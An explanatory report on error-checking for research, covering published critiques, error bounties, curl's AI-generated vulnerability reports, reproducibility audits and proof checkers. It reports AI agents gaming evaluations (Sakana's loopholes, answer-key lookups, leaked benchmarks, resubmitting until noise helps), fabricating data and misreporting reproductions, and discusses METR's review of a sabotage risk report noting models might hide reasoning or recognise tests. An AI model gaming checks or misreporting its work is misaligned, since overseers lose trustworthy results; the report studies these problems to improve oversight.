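Most published critiques dispute what the results mean. Of the 58 that Hardwicke and colleagues examined, 45 questioned the interpretation, 19 the design, 19 the analysis and only three how the researchers had carried out the study; some raised several problems. Critics seldom had the material to examine the studies more closely, and 51 of the critiques contained no new data or analysis.

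Only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. Authors replied to 44, and in 41 of those they said their conclusions still stood. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge who was right, so some of the critics may have been mistaken.

PubPeer has a better record. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications reported on the site, 21.5% of which were corrected. According to *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science* (2023), Bordignon found that PubPeer comments did more to correct the literature than critical citations in later papers.

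Corrections can take years. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* covers 891 papers that researchers had raised concerns about, often because the data looked false. Of 210 journals, 156 had not reached a conclusion on any of their papers. Three journals that had resolved some cases took a median of 22, 31 and 34 months. Attention may speed up corrections. Retractions of COVID-19 papers took eight months on average, according to *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024), while *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports a median of 22 months in a less prominent field.

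Many of those cases involved suspected fraud, which journals have to investigate. Authors who acknowledge an honest mistake can correct a blog post or preprint the same day. That speed matters in alignment, where results soon go out of date.

### Two errors that outsiders found

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that rewrites common machine-learning operations as faster programs for Nvidia's chips. The company claimed that the new programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that the agent had exploited loopholes in the evaluation. Sakana apologised. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising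 its paper and results.

Outsiders could settle this dispute because speed can be measured unambiguously and they had the programs. Outsiders can also find a mistake that runs through a whole literature. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that credited reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, with improving models' reasoning. The papers had understated how well the models performed before this training, an error that both authors and reviewers had missed. The claimed improvements disappeared when measured against the correct baselines.

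The other case comes from alignment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts. They then defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

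incoherence = variance / total error

"The Hot Mess of AI" reported that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The accompanying blog post suggested that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of goals the models weren't trained to pursue.

The LessWrong user RobertM replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that incoherence had stayed the same or fallen as models got larger in most of the experiments. RobertM also objected to the definition of incoherence, because a model that almost never errs still counts as highly incoherent if its few errors vary. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questioned the finding that models are more incoherent when they reason for longer. The test questions might explain this, if long reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible.

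Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, revised the blog post to make the definition explicit, conceded that parts of it had been "sloppy" and apologised. But he defended the paper, pointing out that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three experimental settings. RobertM had been hasty too, and edited the critique after a commenter questioned its account of the paper. The exchange produced a more careful blog post but didn't settle the fuzzy question of what the experiments imply about much more capable systems.

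The same thing happened with AI 2027, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, an outsider found errors in the model behind the forecast's dates. Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, agreed to several changes but disagreed about the method. All these critics chose work that had already attracted a lot of attention.

### What authors need to publish

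A finished paper doesn't always show how an AI system got its results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that carry out research and write it up. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying models could not have seen the answers in training.

Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the final test data. They favoured high scorers even when the earlier results were weak, so lucky results were more likely to be reported. The systems also sometimes made up datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without mentioning it in the paper.

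Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to judge whether pieces of research had such flaws. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the code and the logs of the whole process. They recommend that journals and conferences require the code and logs for AI-generated research.

Publishing data can also expose problems. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that problems with a public dataset made some of a paper's figures hard to reproduce. The authors investigated and found that their analysis had not screened participants the way the paper described. They say the corrected results are similar to the originals.

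The table lists what readers would need from an AI-generated alignment study, with an error that each item could reveal.

| Material | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Code | The agent exploited a loophole in the evaluation, as Sakana's did |
| Data | The researchers excluded different cases from those the paper describes |
| Agent logs | The agent resubmitted an unchanged method until noise raised its score, as some did in Anthropic's August study |
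| Failed runs | The reported result is only the luckiest of 150 attempts |
| Prompts and settings | An output limit cut off the model's answers, as in Epoch AI's October test |

Some developers already release part of this. For example, Wen and colleagues published the code for their automated weak-to-strong researcher. But a full record may be too long for anyone to read. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* has tried to make such records manageable by having agents state their hypothesis in advance and supply a script that repeats the experiment with one click. The commenter has not yet found any version of this useful.

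### Outside review of company safety arguments

Companies keep some of the most important evidence confidential, including evidence for overall assessments of how likely a new system is to be safe. In 2025 Anthropic released a trial version of such an assessment, in which it argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, to examine the argument.

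METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. Its reviewers had access to:

- the report without redactions, and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team
- sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and internal evidence about Opus 4's abilities
- Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions and to follow-up questions
- one employee, whom they interviewed to check the company's answers

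Part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That is less reassuring if training penalised the model for what it wrote while reasoning, because it may have learned to conceal bad intentions instead of giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible and revised the report. Someone with access only to the public version could not have discovered this.

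The number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three over successive drafts. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to act on bad goals without writing about them, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

The review was limited because METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model and managed to interview only one employee. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, could not publish the checklist answers and had to let Anthropic read the review before publication, although Anthropic changed nothing. Finally, METR judged Anthropic's argument rather than building an independent case, which is easier but may miss risks that Anthropic did not consider.

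Anthropic has continued the arrangement. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR again saw redacted passages and a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

### What openness costs

Alignment research can reveal how to build more capable models. The passages Anthropic removed from its 2025 report described its data filtering, its training methods and the differences between its model generations. METR agreed that publishing these passages would plausibly help competitors. Anthropic marked each cut in the public version, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate, so readers at least know where information is missing.

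Published test questions can also end up in training data. A model might then score well because it has seen the answers, or recognise the test and behave better than usual. Luo and colleagues consider this contamination almost inevitable with existing datasets. METR's 2025 review includes a canary, a unique string of characters that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training, but this works only if they look for it. Researchers can also keep some questions secret, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks, or publish a method for generating new questions.

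Poor work also wastes attention, because a reader has to spend time on a paper to find out that it is bad. Spending 10 hours on each of the 4,000 papers that Maier's agents could write in a year would take outsiders 22 working years. Developers could reduce this burden by publishing a few selected results as papers and putting the remaining attempts in a searchable archive.

Staged release is a compromise between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. A developer can give a few trusted reviewers the full record, then widen access as it removes sensitive details or fixes weaknesses the reviewers find. METR's first review began this way, with a small team that could not share the material with most of its colleagues. The disadvantage is that fewer people examine the record, and the developer usually chooses them.

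### Where publication lowers the threshold

Outside criticism usually comes after reviewers have accepted a paper. In the break-even model, it therefore mainly reduces L, the loss from an accepted flawed output, by stopping people from relying on the result. The reduction depends on how many of the remaining flaws outsiders find and how quickly they find them.

The table is based on the earlier example with one ordinary reviewer, and on the assumption that a flawed result does its harm evenly over two years. The 2% roughly matches the share of journal articles with a published critique, which is generous because it counts every critique as correct. The 50% for prominent papers is invented.

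| Kind of paper | Remaining flaws found | Time until correction | Break-even soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | None | Never | 57.9% |
| Typical | 2% | Immediate | 57.4% |
| Prominent | 50% | 22 months | 57.0% |
| Prominent | 50% | 8 months | 48.9% |
| Prominent | 50% | Immediate | 42.9% |

Publication also lets more people use a result, which raises both the value of sound work and the harm from flawed work. If both doubled, break-even soundness would fall only to 55%. Review also takes volunteers' time, which counts against its benefits.

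Open publication helps most with prominent work on crisp tasks, when authors publish the code and correct mistakes quickly. On fuzzy tasks, critics can still get authors to withdraw exaggerated claims, which reduces the harm if readers then rely on the work less. By contrast, arranged review of a company's safety argument can catch a larger share of flaws before a model's release, when a missed flaw could do great harm, but nobody has measured how many such reviews catch. Publication changes almost nothing for the thousands of AI-written papers that no one would choose to read, unless someone assigns a reader.

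## Do error bounties work?

An error bounty pays people for finding mistakes, which gives them a reason to examine papers they would otherwise ignore. A trial in psychology had published only four reviews by July 2025, but one found a major error. Software projects have used bounties for much longer, and AI tools now find software errors faster than people can confirm them.

### How software bounties work

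Companies such as Microsoft and Google pay outsiders who report security vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, ran a similar scheme until early 2026. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how seven experienced maintainers handled each report. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.) They tested any code that came with the report, questioned the reporter and decided whether the problem was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. They and the reporter then rated each vulnerability's severity as low, medium, high or critical. Assessing a report took from hours to several days, and only a small fraction of reports described real vulnerabilities.

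A fault is fairly easy to confirm when the report includes a reproducer, a short program that triggers it. A maintainer who runs the program sees the same crash as the reporter, so they don't have to argue about whether the fault exists, though they may still disagree about how serious it is. Because payment usually rises with severity, reporters have a motive to exaggerate, and a bounty needs an agreed severity scale and a judge with the final say. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes a complaint that reporters label every report critical.

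Authors can also run small bounties themselves. The computer scientist Donald Knuth traditionally credits $2.56 to the first reader who finds an error in some of his books, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). The psychologist Ruben Arslan set aside €2,500 for errors in his own research. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he promises to pay within two months or argue that the report was not a bug. Both schemes let the author judge the reports. That may be fine for small sums and honest authors, but an AI company judging errors in its own safety research would have much more to lose by admitting one.

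### The ERROR project

Arslan, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey lead ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), which pays people to check influential psychology papers. The University of Bern's *ERROR* lists its budget as 250,000 Swiss francs, about $289,000, for February 2024 to January 2028. The team chooses the papers, recruits a reviewer for each, passes messages between reviewers and authors, and decides how severe any errors are. Reviewers look for bugs in code, mismatches between the code and the text, inaccurate citations, and statistics that don't support the conclusions.

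Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes the payments:

| Recipient | Reason | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | Up to 1,000 francs |
| Reviewer | Finding errors | Up to 2,500 francs more, depending on severity |
| Author | Answering questions and sharing data | 250 francs |
| Author | The reviewer finds only minor errors or none | Another 250 francs |

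A reviewer who finds no errors gets at least $285, or about 250 francs, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*.

The team plans to review about 100 papers. This would cost 150,000 francs if each reviewer earned the full fee but no bonus, and 375,000 if every paper earned the top bonus. The budget is therefore enough only if disastrous errors are fairly rare.

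ERROR needs authors' consent, partly because they often hold the only copies of the data and code. By August 2024, its team had selected 134 papers, but only 17 authors had agreed. Most of the others did not reply, while some had lost their data or could not legally share it. Authors who expect their work to pass a check are probably more willing to agree, so ERROR may underestimate how common errors are.

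Reviewers are also hard to find. Hussey says they may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know which errors are likely. Many suitable people are doctoral students or postdocs, who could harm their careers by criticising a senior researcher. Hussey has taught a master's course on error detection since 2023, partly to increase the supply of reviewers.

To finish on time, ERROR would have to publish a review about every two weeks. In *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Elson reported four reviews in total. At its pace up to then, the project would complete about 11 by January 2028.

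One of the four reviews found a major error that affected a core conclusion of a paper by Hehman and colleagues, which had linked police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. ERROR (2025) recommended a correction, and the authors publicised the finding themselves. But four papers are too few to show how common major errors are in psychology. Even if the four were a random sample, the true share with major errors could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

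### The first review

The cognitive neuroscientist Jan Wessel volunteered a 2018 paper. He chose one he had written alone so that no former student would share the blame for any mistakes. The paper examined a task that measures how people stop themselves from acting, and its literature review found that about 40% of studies using such tasks had unsuitable settings.

Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, rechecked a tenth of the papers in that literature review. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that he found a coding mistake in a figure, some papers the search had missed and some values Wessel had miscopied. None of these affected the results.

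Wessel then asked his trainees to recheck every paper. They found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and never caught it. Using a simulation he wrote, he estimated a 96% chance that ERROR's review had left at least one error in the data. The journal's editor decided that the known errors did not warrant a correction.

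Some errors probably remained, even though copying numbers from papers is a well-defined task and everyone involved cooperated. Poldrack also had a narrower job than an ordinary reviewer. He checked whether Wessel had done the work correctly but did not look for flaws in the design or interpretation, where most published critiques of papers find fault.

### Is it worth a reviewer's time?

A reviewer gains financially if:

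base fee + expected bonus > hours × hourly wage

Suppose one paper in four has a serious error and the reviewer always finds it. If the reviewer earns $285 for a sound paper and $1,000 for a seriously flawed one, the average payment is $464. On more generous terms, if every review earns the full 1,000-franc fee and one in four also earns the top bonus, the average is about $1,880.

Wessel mentioned a postdoc salary of $58,000, or roughly $32 an hour. At that wage, 20 hours of checking is worth about $640, which the higher payment easily covers but the lower one does not. Neither payment is enough for the alignment researchers whom Anthropic paid $150 an hour, since the same check would take $3,000 worth of their time. A bounty at ERROR's rates could therefore attract postdocs, but it would have to rely on goodwill to attract better-paid specialists.

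The bonus does have an advantage over a flat fee, because it rewards reviewers for continuing to look. With $2,890 at stake, an extra hour is worthwhile for the postdoc if it raises the chance of finding the error by more than about one percentage point, while the alignment researcher would need about five points.

Some of ERROR's difficulties would be smaller for AI-generated research. A developer can release an agent's code, data and logs without asking an author's permission, and a junior reviewer who finds a mistake is less likely to offend a senior colleague.

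### What AI did to curl's bounty

During 2025, curl received a growing number of false vulnerability reports written by AI. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg dissects one that described a crash in a function that did not exist. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts, and shaming them publicly helped only a little. The project ended its bounty on February 1, 2026, and its current policy offers no rewards.

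By spring, the false reports had nearly disappeared, but the total kept rising. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported about twice as many submissions as in 2025. The curl team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the AI reports began. Ending the payments may have deterred people from sending junk. But AI tools were also improving, and more than two dozen other software projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Whatever the cause, curl no longer needed to pay to receive many reports.

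By October, the team was receiving more reports than it could handle. In his weekly report of October 24, 2026, Stenberg described a spell of about 10 new reports a day, which took up most of his week. He wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. Most were accurate but far too long.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

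| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Even so, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. Many of those problems were theoretical and no user had ever run into them, and the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

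### Who confirms the reports?

In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week. Ten a day would be 70 a week, and if each took only four hours to assess, they would occupy seven people full time. If 11% were confirmed, as in Anthropic's scan, the maintainers would spend about 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability. More accurate reports don't necessarily reduce the work. Stenberg finds that better reports take longer to assess, presumably because nonsense is easier to dismiss.

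Knuth also struggles to keep up with error reports. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports sent after November 25 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. He insists on verifying everything himself, and a random sample showed that the vast majority of recent reports repeated earlier ones. As many as 300 arrived on some days, according to Faisal's *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (2026). If all 300 were new, the rewards would cost $768, but checking them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

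When errors become easy to find, much of the work of running a bounty shifts to the people who confirm them. Paying only the first finder saves money on duplicates, but someone still has to identify them. A public list of known errors would help, as long as the judges can keep it up to date.

Since October 26, 2026, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says such reports make up over 90% of submissions. The change doesn't reduce the work per report, but it may spread it among more people. A research bounty could also require a small deposit with each report and refund it if the error is real. That would discourage careless reports, though not accurate reports of trivial mistakes.

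Published papers are starting to get similar treatment. *Gemini Scientific Peer Reviews* used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to audit more than 1,000 papers in biology and biomedicine. The AI read only the main text, so it could flag material as missing when it was in a supplementary file. People can submit that material and ask for a ruling, so disputed findings will take some expert time however accurate such tools become.

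Checking error reports could take a large share of the time alignment researchers have for review. If Maier's 936 agents wrote 4,000 papers a year, and each paper attracted ten reports that took an hour each to check, the checking would take 40,000 hours a year. That is 30% of the time the field's estimated 730 researchers would provide if they each spent a tenth of their working hours on review.

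Cheap AI research also makes fraud more attractive. A commenter on Gelman's blog worried that authors might plant errors and split the reward with a friend. Elson replied that hiding an error and hoping the paper becomes influential is a poor way to earn a few thousand francs. ERROR also does not let authors nominate their own papers or reviewers. But an agent's method in Anthropic's August study cost about $6. At that price, someone could generate hundreds of flawed papers and collect a bounty on each, so the organizers of an alignment bounty would have to choose which papers are eligible.

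### Which alignment errors suit a bounty?

By August 2024, the ERROR team had applied for funding to extend its reviews to AI research. In alignment, coding errors would be the easiest to include. Suppose a script counts a model's unanswered questions as honest answers. The person who finds the bug can submit a one-line fix, and the judge can rerun the analysis to see how much the result changes. The rules could set the payment in advance, with a small reward if the reported drop in deception shrinks slightly and a large one if it disappears.

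A judge has no equivalent test for an unsupported inference. If a critic disputes what a model's clean record in 1,000 honesty tests implies about its successor, payment depends on the judge's opinion. Critics would then have a reason to write whatever the judge finds persuasive, and they could dispute an inference in almost any paper on a fuzzy question.

Reviewers may still be able to check part of an inference. If the 1,000 tests are a random sample of the model's conversations, finding zero lies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Claiming that these tests show a rate below 0.01% would be a statistical error, and a bounty could pay reviewers for finding it.

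Judging an error's importance can be difficult even when the facts are clear. The reports from Anthropic's scanner were mostly right about curl's code, but the maintainers agreed that only 5 of the 45 problems it called vulnerabilities were vulnerabilities. An alignment bounty would face similar disputes about whether a confirmed mistake affects a paper's conclusion.

### Effect on break-even soundness

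Bounties mainly raise the detection rate, d, and the review cost, c. The next table uses the earlier example, in which one reviewer catches half of all serious flaws. It assumes that a bounty finds half of the checkable flaws the reviewer missed and none of the uncheckable ones. The costs are invented and include rewards and the time spent confirming reports.

| Arrangement | Detection rate | Review cost | Break-even soundness |
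|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 60% of flaws checkable, few useless reports | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 60% of flaws checkable, many useless reports | 0.65 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 20% of flaws checkable, few useless reports | 0.55 | 1.5 | 0.58 |

When 60% of the flaws are checkable, the bounty is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.3 units to the cost of reviewing each output. When only 20% are checkable, even a well-run bounty makes almost no difference.

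Discarding every paper with a confirmed error could raise a developer's false-rejection rate, f, since Wessel's paper had several and its results still held. If error reports arrive after people have started using a result, the bounty instead reduces L, the loss from an accepted flaw, like other criticism after publication.

A bounty could also help estimate p, the share of outputs that are sound. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues say the project's main goals include measuring how common errors are and comparing the benefits of error detection with its costs. An AI developer could avoid ERROR's selection bias from relying on volunteered papers by choosing its agents' papers at random. Checking 50 of them at $3,000 each would cost $150,000 and estimate the share of sound papers to within about 14 percentage points, although any errors the reviewers missed would make the estimate too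 high.

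## What do reproducibility rules and proof checkers settle?

People can settle a dispute over an error quickly when both sides can run the same test. Reproducibility rules make this possible for experiments by asking authors for the code and data behind their results. Proof checkers, programs that check each step of a formal proof, do the same for mathematics. Either can save a reviewer hours of work. AI agents can now audit a paper's code in under an hour, and in October 2026 a company's agents finished translating a 15,000-page proof into a form a computer could check. But even a result that reproduces perfectly may not support the conclusion drawn from it.

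### Ways to repeat a study

Rerunning a study's original code on its original data can expose missing files, miscopied numbers and invented results, but it won't reveal a bug in the scoring script, because the script produces the same wrong number every time.

Replicating a study means answering the same question with new code or new data. A second team that writes its own scoring script probably won't repeat a bug in the first team's script, and a second set of test questions shows whether the first set was unusual.

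Researchers can also test whether the conclusion holds in new settings, such as larger models or longer conversations. Chen and colleagues did some of this in Anthropic's August study, using a hidden benchmark and larger models. This kind of repetition is the most informative for alignment, because people want to know how future systems will behave. But someone has to decide which settings matter, and that is a fuzzy task.

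Most reproducibility rules cover only rerunning experiments, and researchers get little credit for reproducibility work beyond that. The ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. The challenge is now an official track of NeurIPS, which received more than 30,000 ordinary submissions in 2026.

### What journals and conferences ask for

NeurIPS has authors complete a checklist about their experimental procedures and computing resources. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined a decade of papers at five leading AI conferences and found that the share with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. An earlier study reproduced 86% of papers that shared both, but only 33% of those that shared data alone. Using those rates, the 2026 paper estimates that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%, though it did not rerun any experiments.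 The improvement began before conferences introduced checklists, so the checklists may have contributed little to it.

Releasing some code also doesn't mean releasing all of it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to inspect 100 randomly chosen papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Of these, 87 had released code, but there were only eight for which the agent could find the code behind every result it traced. Iversen and colleagues add that conferences rarely verify the checklists.

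STAI-X, a small 2026 conference, checked whether its papers' results could be reproduced and left papers with unresolved problems out of its proceedings. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how this worked for 36 papers. Authors listed the command that produces each figure or table, the expected output and anything they could not share. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each result, a second agent checked its findings, and human reviewers decided which findings to send to the authors. The reviewers sent 20 requests, covering ten papers, about problems such as missing code and mismatches between the code and the text. The authors' repairs and explanations eventually satisfied the reviewers on all 20, although some results still needed too many resources to reproduce in full.

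The Alignment Journal is more lenient. It strongly encourages authors to share code and data but does not require it. Reviewers take reproducibility into account, and if the authors withhold something needed to repeat the work, the reviewer's published abstract should include a warning. This policy suits a journal meant mostly for theorems and conceptual arguments, and a strict rule could exclude studies of confidential models.

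A stricter rule would be reasonable for AI-generated research, because an agent can save everything it does, though agents don't always do so. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 code repositories produced by automated research agents and found that 92 lacked the material for a reliable check. In 79 of those, the missing material was a dataset or a trained model.

Reading an agent-written paper is a poor substitute for checking its files. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between paper and code in 18% to 33% of papers, depending on which of three agents wrote them, and all three agents' scores fell when reviewers could see the files. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites a study in which experts reviewed ten agent-written manuscripts that an automated review had accepted. Of the expert reviews, 59% flagged fabricated or unsupported claims.

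### What agents find when they rerun papers

Several groups used AI agents to check published work on a large scale in 2026. SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the 168 papers that ICML chose for talks, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, ran a public challenge to reproduce ICML papers, with free computing for 750 entrants and $4,000 in prizes. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days. In economics, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran a language model on the code and data that authors had deposited with five journals, as they describe in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026).

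| Audit | Papers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAI, reported by Huxiu | 105 completed | 34 papers reproduced more than 40% of their claims, and 8 more than 80% |
| Hugging Face, reported by Abid | 2,226 | 266 reproduced fully; 23% had a claim that a team falsified or contested |
| Dong and colleagues | 36 papers with 133 results | The code produced fresh output for 48 results |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 4,452 | Discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices |

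These figures don't mean that most papers are wrong, because many of SAI's attempts failed due to missing files, incomplete instructions or outdated software, and some papers relied on public models that were no longer available. Dong and colleagues found that 68 of the 85 failed checks needed no action from the authors, usually because the authors had already declared the limitation or the experiment was too long to run. Three of the 48 successful checks did need action, because working code can still do something different from what the paper describes.

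The checkers also make mistakes. In the Hugging Face challenge, different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and the organisers withdrew one accusation after finding that the team behind it had compared running times in different units. Dong and colleagues cite another test in which agents that lacked the necessary files sometimes reported the paper's own numbers as if they had reproduced them. A script can mislead in the same way if it reprints a saved table instead of recalculating it.

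Even so, the better tools are accurate enough to be useful. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of the discrepancies reported by Iversen and colleagues' agent and judged 1.7% incorrect, or 10% counting trivial ones. The Hugging Face challenge also found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in the text. But without a full list of the papers' errors, these audits can't measure what share the agents missed.

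The money and time required depend on how much of the experiment the agent repeats. SAI's median cost for a full reproduction was about $8,900, roughly three times what the Alignment Journal's founders consider reasonable for reviewing a paper. Seventeen papers cost more than $100,000 each. In repeat audits of ten STAI-X papers, Dong and colleagues' agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper, but it skipped whatever did not fit its time limit.

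Agents' own experiments can take much less computing to repeat. Each of the 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study had to run within about 30 minutes on one processor, so rerunning them all would take at most about 800 hours on one processor. Specialised agents may reduce the computing needed further. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, that surpassed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training.

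### Do people still find more errors?

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published findings in quantitative social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used an AI assistant, and others let the AI lead. They reported that the human-only teams found the most major errors. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams and were also better at testing whether a finding survived reasonable changes to the analysis.

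The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the study in 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, but the first version came out in 2025, so its AI tools were far weaker than the agents in the 2026 audits. Its ranking of the teams may no longer hold, especially for finding bugs in code. The study is still evidence that giving reviewers an AI tool doesn't automatically help them find more errors.

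### The 936 agents' own audits

The trial that Maier describes comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues. The trial's 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When other agents recalculated headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

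One laboratory's agents founded a journal in the final week, and it handled 1,408 AI-written reviews for $52.65 in total. Those reviewers saw only the text. During an outage, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
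- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

The editor warned the other agents, and in under two minutes one of them checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and retracted the paper. It had reported 91.7% accuracy. Without the leak, accuracy was 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

Running the code also showed which criticisms mattered. A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of 120 tests of minor ones. About half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, and a person would have had trouble telling which ones from the text.

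The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. That is a basic mistake, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, and anyone who reran the analysis would get the same plot.

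### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning as well as the numbers. Lean, a widely used proof checker, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

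Suppose someone defines an even number as 2k, where k is a whole number, and wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the two numbers as 2k and 2m, and their sum as 2(k + m). The proof checker's kernel confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) and that k + m is a whole number, so the sum meets the definition and a reviewer doesn't have to trust the author or read the proof.

The reviewer does have to read the definition. If it mistakenly let k be a fraction, 3 would count as even, because 3 = 2 × 1.5. Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

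Reviewers also need to check axioms, because Lean accepts them without proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, where nobody could yet prove this famous theorem. To leave out the proofs, van Doorn openly added an axiom that lets any statement be proved. An agent could hide the same axiom in a long proof, but a reviewer would catch it by having Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on.

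### The classification of finite simple groups

Van Doorn's theorem was the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. It states that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

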